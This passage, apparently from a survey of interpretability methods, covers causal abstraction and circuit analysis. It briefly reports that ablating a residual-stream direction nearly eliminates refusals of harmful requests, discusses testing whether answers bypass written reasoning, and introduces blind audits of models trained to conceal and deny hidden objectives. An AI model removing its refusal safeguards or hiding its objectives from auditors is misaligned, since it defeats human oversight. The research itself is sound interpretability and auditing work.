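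Zero ablation removes more than the information about the name. Later layers may rely on a contribution of about 10 from this head whatever the answer is, and losing it could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to names. Mean ablation preserves that contribution, but the head never produces a value of exactly 10. Resample ablation uses only values that the head produces, but they may not fit the rest of the activations. In this example, the replacement also equals the original half the time. The choice of ablation method can affect which circuit a researcher finds, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

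Removing enough components will damage any network, whether or not they have a special role in the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare a circuit with a random control set that has the same number of components of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

If accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 80% without the control set and 35% without the circuit, then necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

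### A patch that bypasses the model's own route

A researcher can replace only the projection of a component's output onto a direction v, rather than the whole output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small worked example.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the output is g = h₂ + h₃. The activation is (2, 0, 1) for input A and (0, 0, 0) for input B, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. The third coordinate produces the whole difference in output. The first coordinate also differs between the inputs, but the output does not depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is zero for both inputs.

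Now take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch A's value along v into B:

h′_B = h_B + [v·(h_A − h_B)]v = (1, 1, 0).

The output is now 1, as it is for A, but the third coordinate is still zero. The patch took the difference between A and B from the coordinate that the model doesn't use and moved it into the dormant one, so the result only seems to show that v carries the information behind the output.

A necessity test does not catch the problem. Patching B's value along v into A gives (1, −1, 1), and the output is 0, as it is for B. The direction passes both tests even though it has no component along the coordinate that normally matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the ignored and dormant parts separately. Patching only the first coordinate from A into B gives (2, 0, 0), and patching only the second gives (0, 0, 0). The output is 0 in both cases, which exposes the bypass.

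The danger depends on how the researcher found v. If they searched for whichever direction makes patches succeed, v might well combine an ignored coordinate with a dormant one. This is less likely if v is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, because a coordinate that is the same for both kinds cancels out. In the example, this difference is (2, 0, 1), which includes the third coordinate but not the dormant one.

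Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues had defined an illusion too broadly, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet the definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The three-coordinate example does not settle this dispute, because it shows that a bypass is possible but not how often trained networks contain one.

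### Backup components and unnatural activations

Redundancy can make a component look less important than it is, whereas a bypass makes a direction look more important. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over copying the right name when a researcher ablates the heads that usually do it. Ablating the usual heads might therefore lower the logit difference only from 3.2 to 2.9, even if they supplied most of it in the intact model. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a null result does not prove a component irrelevant. A researcher could ablate the suspected backups at the same time, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. The model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost 490,000 groups of three.

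Interventions can also push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, where the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest checks such as pushing equally far along random directions, using replacement values that occur naturally, varying the strength of the push, and measuring performance on unrelated tasks. They advise choosing the checks to suit the claim. If an edit also harms an unrelated task, it is less specific than claimed, but its effect on the intended task may still be real.

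Edits to SAE features need an extra precaution. If a researcher changes a feature and replaces h with the SAE's new reconstruction, the model also loses whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. To avoid this, the researcher can add only the change to the original activation:

h′ = h + W_d(f′ − f),

where f and f′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. If the researcher changes nothing, this formula returns h exactly, whereas the plain reconstruction could already alter the output.

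### How stable circuits are

Researchers usually find one circuit and present it as the circuit for the task. Li and Subramani tested whether such circuits are consistent across examples and specific to a task, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples. Patching would have required a separate run for each component, so they estimated the effects with two faster gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

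When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent within a task but not specific to it. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 89% of an example's components under EAP-IG and 78% under RelP. However, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit under EAP-IG, and 5.4 points more under RelP. The circuits for different tasks shared many of the same MLP blocks, which probably explains why removing them harmed every task.

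Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. They captured something specific to each task, since ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's. But in the median case, the circuit included only about 4% of the neurons identified by the estimates on a single example.

The two estimates also disagreed with each other, and changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Of the heads and blocks in either method's circuit for the same task, only 23% were in both. By the same measure, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average.

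Circuits with different connections can still implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task, in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But connections that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped with the others, and the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

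Repeated searches within the same frequency band also found different circuits that performed the same computation. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same procedure showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function. On the copying task, though, the tests could have missed a specialised circuit with an advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

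They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on which connections the researcher leaves intact. Keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, as many studies do, gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected connections. A high score can therefore be due largely to connections outside the proposed circuit.

Sheng and Fu compared two transformers that predict steps in simple logical proofs, an ordinary model and one trained to keep 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap between the models' top ten attention heads was high when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much lower with random tie-breaking. A claim that the two models share a circuit could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about how to break ties.

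More encouragingly, they found that the circuit for proofs that combine several rules contained components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on accuracy on the single-rule ones. An intervention can therefore be specific to a task, at least in a model trained in a way that makes its circuits smaller. Researchers also need to state which circuit they extracted and how they compared it with others, as Sheng and Fu recommend.

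### Claims registered before the test

A claim about a circuit can also be wrong because of chance. To test a claim such as "patching some set of at most three heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time", researchers typically try many sets on one batch of prompts and check whether the best one passes. He and colleagues tested this practice on six GPT-2 models. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true rate of the best set, which made the claim false. The claim still passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

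Sampling noise and selection explain these errors. For a true rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 0.7 with 2,000, both larger than the half-point gap. Choosing the best of many sets also favours sets that happened to do well on that batch.

He and colleagues use a test that keeps a running score for each set of heads. A simplified version compares a success rate of 95% with one of 90%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is

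0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the experimenter checks it after every trial. If the true rate is 95%, the score typically reaches 20 after roughly 180 trials. The full test considers many possible success rates and averages the scores over the candidate sets. In 3,600 audits of claims that were false by half a point, it never asserted one.

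The number of interventions needed depends on how far the success rate is above the threshold. In GPT-2 Small, the best three heads had a success rate of 90.5%, and certifying that they exceeded 90% took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In another model with the same design, the best two heads had a rate of 97.5%, and certification took 391 interventions. The information distance D* shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold, so a gap 15 times smaller should require about 225 times as many interventions, which is close to the actual ratio of 240.

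He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before the first live trial, they wrote a file listing the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of trials. Every live trial used a newly drawn pair of prompts and a real intervention.

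He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set also passed on a separate sample. Because they registered claims that the pilot had already supported, and ran only the tests that fitted their budget, the result does not mean that 99% of circuit claims are true. They also registered the claims in their own file rather than in an independent registry. Still, the audits show that researchers can commit to a claim and a budget before testing it, as in a clinical trial.

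Showing that no smaller set of heads would suffice takes many more interventions. Ruling out each head on its own took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. He and colleagues could certify the exact size of the smallest sufficient set for 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the smallest set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

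A certificate protects against chance results but can still be misinterpreted. It means that swapping the outputs of the certified heads together at the last token usually changes the answer. It does not establish what the heads represent, and earlier components may have done most of the computation.

The same method can test claims about directions. He and colleagues used 120 to 200 live trials per model to certify that removing some direction from the residual stream largely stops refusals in the five models that refused most of a set of 572 harmful requests. Removing the direction cut the models' refusal rates on these requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made them refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.

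The candidate directions were differences between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which makes a bypass through a dormant coordinate less likely. But the claim was only that some direction has this effect, so others might work equally well. He and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so the figures do not show how often the models went on to provide harmful help.

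### Testing whether answers depend on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors may read it to find out how the model reached its conclusion. But auditors cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the answer depended on this text. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) uses patching to address this question.

They run a model on one prompt that includes reasoning and another that leaves it out. At each layer, they replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the second run and record the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, Δ_r. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen other tokens and record the fall Δ_c. The score at that layer is

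(Δ_r − Δ_c) / (Δ_r + Δ_c),

with negative values and very small effects set to zero. If Δ_r is 0.6 and Δ_c is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A score near zero is a possible sign that the answer bypasses the reasoning.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied this to 11 models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The average score over all layers ranged from zero for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for a Phi model. On 20 school mathematics problems, DialoGPT-large, an older model, scored zero on five and reached 0.87 on another.

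This is weak evidence about whether models use their own reasoning. The reasoning in the StrategyQA prompts consisted of facts and evidence supplied with the dataset, not text the model had written. Nearly all scores on TruthfulQA were zero, but those prompts contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no reasoning for the answer to depend on. The run without reasoning was also shorter, so the same token position in that run held unrelated text or none. Two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in the results, which looks like a mistake.

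Even with better data, a low score would be ambiguous. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may process the reasoning in its early layers and move the relevant information to other tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depended on them.

In a stronger experiment, the model would write its own reasoning, and an auditor would then change one step so that it leads to a different answer, keeping the text the same length. Patching activations between the two versions could show at which layers the answer depends on that step. The auditor could answer part of the question without using activations, by editing the step in the text and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

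### Steering along a social attribute

Auditors often test for bias by changing an applicant's stated gender or race and comparing the model's decisions. But a model may also infer these attributes from a name, a dialect or other details. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the attribute inside the model instead. They first find a direction v for it, using texts that express it to different degrees, and remove or neutralise explicit mentions of it in the test prompts. They then replace the activation h with

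h′ = h − [(h − h̄₀)·v̂]v̂ + λv,

where h̄₀ is the average activation on neutral texts and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The subtraction removes the attribute signal already in the activation, and the last term adds a chosen amount back. They vary λ from −1 to 1 and fit a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope of this line is the model's sensitivity to the attribute.

One study used steering and changes to the prompt to test models for bias in simulated decisions about criminal convictions, credit, university admissions and medical diagnosis. Most models showed little bias on admissions and diagnosis with either method. On credit, changing the stated gender altered Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of bad credit by less than 1 percentage point, whereas steering gave a score 5 points higher for men.

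The results for convictions are harder to interpret. The only evidence in each case was something the defendant had said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. The table gives the bias scores in percentage points, where positive values mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect changed in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Steering, direction from dialect texts | Steering, direction from texts on racial identity |
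|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul 7B (trained on legal text) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering is the more robust method, because the two steering directions always agree on who is worse off, while the two prompt tests sometimes disagree. However, the prompts that stated the defendant's race also revealed a clear dependence on race in all four models, in the opposite direction to steering. Only the dialect test made most of the models look nearly unbiased. The models may have learned to be more lenient when a prompt mentions that someone is Black, but these figures are not enough to confirm this.

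The effect sizes are not directly comparable either, because a steering score is the change in convictions per unit of λ, while a prompt score is the difference between two groups of prompts. So Saul's steering score of 19.66 and prompt score of 2.91 do not show that the dialect test missed six-sevenths of the bias.

It is also uncertain whether the steering directions represent race. A direction from dialect texts might partly track informal language, which could affect convictions. The direction from texts on racial identity helps check this, and it gave similar results for three of the models. For Saul, the score fell from 19.66 to 4.62, although the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. Cyberey and colleagues also report that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the decisions.

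Real defendants and loan applicants encounter the model through text, so sensitivity to steering matters most if ordinary text can produce the same shift. Cyberey and colleagues altered the prompts in another way and report finding biases that their original behavioural test had missed. An auditor could use steering in this way to decide where a behavioural test needs to be more thorough.

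## Testing a proposed causal model of the network

Each intervention in the last section tested whether a single component or direction affects the output. A researcher may also claim that the network works in a series of steps, computing one quantity, combining it with another and producing its answer from the result. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the steps, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the causal model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

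### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that receives three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two and then the third, which gives the causal model

S = x + y

output = S + z.

Take two inputs, a base (2, 3, 4) and a source (6, 1, 5). S is 5 for the base and 7 for the source, and the outputs are 9 and 12. Now run the causal model on the base but set S to 7, its value for the source. The output is 7 + 4 = 11. Other hypotheses about what the network stores predict other outputs:

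| Quantity copied from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| x + y | 11 |
| y + z | 8 |
| x + z | 14 |
| x + y + z | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

The next step is to make the same swap in the network. Suppose that one layer has two units and stores S along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and z along the perpendicular direction w = (−0.8, 0.6). The activation is then h = Su + zw, which is (−0.2, 6.4) for the base and (0.2, 8.6) for the source. Later layers add S and z. To swap S, we replace the base's projection onto u with the source's:

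h′ = h_b + [u·(h_s − h_b)]u = (1.0, 8.0).

This is 7u + 4w, so the network outputs 11, as the causal model predicts. Swapping the first unit alone would give about 8.9, and swapping the second alone would give about 12.1. A researcher who tested only single units would wrongly conclude that the layer does not store S.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. The baseline is the IIA of a swap that does nothing. When x and y are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, two inputs have the same S 6.7% of the time, so the baseline is 6.7%. For a yes-or-no variable, the baseline can easily be 50%, and an IIA of 60% would then be little evidence for the causal model.

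The general definition extends this to every input and intervention. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses τ for the rule that translates the network's states into values of the causal model's variables. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. Real networks seldom meet this condition exactly, and IIA measures how close they come. The patching experiments in the last section fit the same scheme, since *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that measuring how much of an input's effect passes through a component amounts to testing a causal model with three variables in a chain.

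Even a perfect score does not show that the network has added x and y. Suppose the layer instead stores x, y and z along three perpendicular directions, and a later layer adds all three at once. Swapping the plane that holds x and y gives 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, so the network passes the test for S without computing S separately. Swapping only the direction that holds x would reveal the difference. In this network it gives 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, but no direction could do this if the network had already replaced x and y with their sum. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar comparison in GPT-2 Small by measuring the IIA of rival causal models at each layer. These include one for each pair of numbers the network might add first and one in which it adds all three together.

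### Distributed alignment search

In practice, nobody knows u in advance. Earlier work searched through sets of neurons and assumed that different variables occupy different neurons. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the subspace by gradient descent. It rotates the activation space with an orthogonal matrix R and assigns the first k of the d rotated coordinates to the variable. The swapped activation is

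h′ = R⁻¹[(Rh_s)₁…ₖ, (Rh_b)ₖ₊₁…d],

which takes the first k coordinates from the source, keeps the rest from the base, and rotates back. Training chooses R to minimise

L(R) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | bᵢ, h ← h′ᵢ),

where bᵢ is the base input of pair i and yᵢ is the output that the causal model predicts after the swap. In the example above, yᵢ is 11. The network's own weights do not change. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that were not in the training data. The size k has to be chosen by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it too.

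Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects (w, x, y, z) and should answer "yes" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. They proposed a causal model that computes the two equalities and then compares them, and DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA.

They also got 100% IIA on a language task with two sentences that differ in one word, where the proposed variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Like the unsummed x and y, this variable could be split into two parts, here representations of the two words, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them. The relation in the equality network could not be split this way. Both tasks had 100% IIA, so it took a further test to reveal this difference.

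### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS trains the map on the causal model's own predictions, so a sufficiently flexible map might learn to produce those predictions itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a serious problem. It replaces the rotation R with an alignment map φ, which can be any invertible function on a layer's activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

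Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network. The adding network shows roughly why. Each input produces a different activation, so φ can map the activation for (2, 3, 4) to S = 5 in one slot and the remaining information in the others. After a swap puts 7 in the slot, the inverse of φ can map the new values to any activation for which the network outputs 11. The map therefore does the addition, and the network only outputs the result.

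The second assumption is plausible for transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map, already proven to exist, could also be learned by training non-linear maps and comparing them with rotations. On the equality task, IIA with rotations fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate equalities are no longer available there. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

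They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect-object identification, the Mary-and-John task from the last section. In the proposed algorithm, one variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size when the weights were random, although such models cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

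One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into its intermediate variable, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, including the non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the activations seem to contain the information.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that a researcher who uses only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but a test that allows unrestricted maps provides almost no information about the network. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed but did not settle. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the maps should be.

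### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

A network can fit several explanations even without unusual maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

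The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues matched the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of units in every way they could, and found 159 distinct mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also started from circuits and looked for interpretations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. Most of these explanations contradict each other about what the network computes or where.

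Larger networks had more explanations. When each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues caution that these are toy networks and that large language models might behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. They partly tested the effect of scale with a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

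One response is that an explanation need not be unique. If two causal models both predict what an intervention will do, an engineer can use either. This is less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to know whether a variable means "true" or "widely believed". Joshi and colleagues suggest reporting all the hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the evidence. They compare these hypotheses to two iron filings, only one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A researcher could likewise look for an intervention for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results.

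### Restricting the map

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost anything implements almost any computation if we may match physical states to computational states however we like. Geiger and colleagues accept a similarly permissive definition of implementation, because even a strange map lets a researcher control the network's output. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and it is more likely to do so if the map resembles how the network itself handles information.

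Linear maps are a reasonable candidate for the same reason that directions are plausible variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but most researchers have looked only with linear methods, which weakens this evidence. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence do use a non-linear code, in which a vector's direction stands for a symbol and its size for the symbol's position.

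Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a false rule of grammar: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation records gender but has no effect on the verb, while another controls the verb, which is plural when the coordinate is positive. With invented numbers, "the man" might have the activation (−3, −1) and "the woman" (3, −1), so both take a singular verb. Now swap the projection onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from "the woman" into "the man":

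(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).

The verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts. This happens because the swap uses the difference in gender to change the coordinate for the verb, although the network itself never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

They prove that a linear map can always produce a parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another steers the output, and the inputs in each group are close enough together. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Makelov and colleagues' bypass through a dormant direction, described in the previous section, is a special case, since the steering direction in a parasite feature can also be one that the network normally uses.

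The gender rule is implausible, but Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with a plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The model is over 99% accurate at adding two-digit numbers, and it might do this by storing whether the units digits produce a carry. They produce one in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so swapping the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable with rotations alone, but they found one with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the coordinates. Swapping its value changed the answers as predicted, even for sums outside the training data.

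To check whether this was a real carry variable, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along that diagonal did not change the answer, whereas moving along the other changed it by 10. When they repeated the test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, they found a genuine variable: singular subjects already lay in the region where the output verb is singular, and plural subjects in the region where it is plural.

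Removing the two-dimensional space also left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about 99.1% after removing random spaces of the same size. Backup components might have compensated for the loss, so this test alone would not be conclusive. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this candidate is not the model's carry variable, but they do not rule out such a variable elsewhere in Llama.

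### New inputs and untrained networks

Testing on new inputs can identify some maps that have merely memorised their training data. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map for indirect-object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA was low. The same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

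Genuine variables can also help predict behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues on a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. A researcher might locate the relevant variable using prices in one currency, then test the model on prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. If the model maps the new price onto the same variable, it will probably answer correctly. Huang and colleagues found that checking whether the model does this, using only linear maps, predicted its behaviour where other methods could fail.

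However, testing on new inputs might not expose a parasite feature. If the model records carries the same way for new sums, the false variable will keep working.

Untrained networks are another control, as they were for sparse autoencoders, and linear maps did better on this control than non-linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear maps' IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Testing a random network also doesn't show which of two explanations is right for a trained one, because the random network may fit neither.

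### Networks built to contain known variables

Researchers can check a method if they already know what is inside the network. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a program written in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies each intermediate variable and the component that computes it, so any result that differs from this specification is wrong.

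Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so success on compiled models is limited evidence that a method works on trained ones. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a compromise called interchange intervention training, which uses the same kind of swaps as DAS but fixes which units correspond to which variables and adjusts the network's weights until the swaps have the predicted effects. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of small transformers trained with a stricter version of this method, which also discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Researchers can use it to check the results of circuit-finding methods against known circuits in weights that look more natural than compiled ones.

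Failure on such a network is strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence for it, because the designers made sure that a clean causal model exists. A large language model, by contrast, may mix several methods for one task, or store a variable in a form that nobody has thought to propose.

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. The rules determine the board after any list of moves, so researchers know the correct value of each square, although they did not build these variables into the model. Non-linear probes recovered the board much better than linear ones, and editing the activations to match a different board changed the moves the model predicted.

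This looked like a counterexample to linear representation until Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then worked well. The players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and no single direction can mark it as black on both. A variable that seems to need a non-linear map may therefore just need a better definition. The model was small and trained on a single game with exact rules, so the result is only a suggestive precedent for properties such as truth, for which nobody has a complete list of correct values.

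### When two interpretations are equivalent

If many explanations fit one network, a researcher needs to know which of them really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is.

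Their method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same. It then asks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, where similar means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. Each round asks this once for each network. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, then

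congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If a network's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If it is closer only half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, which suggests that the two networks share an interpretation.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting to detect duplicates. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

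On indirect-object identification, average congruity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. If the result holds more widely, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

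The evidence is weaker for these models than for the compiled ones, because the answer treated as correct comes from earlier circuit studies. The method also needs those circuits to make its variants, so a mistake in a circuit would affect both the test and the standard for judging it. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain why. An auditor also could not determine the shared interpretation from high congruity alone.

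### RAVEL and MIB

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can separate several attributes of the same thing in an ordinary language model. For Paris, these attributes include its country, its continent and the language people speak there. Copying the values of the "country" subspace from Tokyo into Paris should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the language. The benchmark scores both requirements, so a method cannot do well by replacing all the model's information about the city. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of DAS trained on both requirements.

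The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) includes tasks with proposed causal variables and scores methods on how well they locate those variables. DAS did best overall, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B comes from this benchmark. Rotations, the maps that DAS normally uses, failed to locate it.

These results are more relevant to large models than results from compiled networks, but they cannot be checked against a known mechanism. Nobody knows whether Llama stores a carry at all, and the benchmark scores a candidate by whether swapping it has the predicted effect. A parasite feature can pass that test. The map that Sutter and colleagues trained would have looked like an improvement over rotations if they had reported only its accuracy. RAVEL's second requirement helps by penalising side effects on the attributes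 it checks, but it would not detect a false variable that does not affect those attributes. A high IIA for a claim about a large model is therefore best treated as a reason to run the further tests that exposed the false carry variable, which are mapping the outputs around the candidate and removing it to see whether the model still gets the answer right.

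## Blind audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

Researchers knew the mechanisms of the compiled networks in the last section because they had written them. Nobody can build a large language model this way, but researchers can train one to have a chosen behaviour and test whether other people can discover it. In such a blind audit, or auditing game, one team gives a model a concealed objective, habit or piece of knowledge, and usually trains the model to deny it. Auditors who do not know the secret then examine the model. The organisers know the answer, so they can compare how often auditors succeed when given access to the activations and when restricted to prompts.

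### A hidden objective

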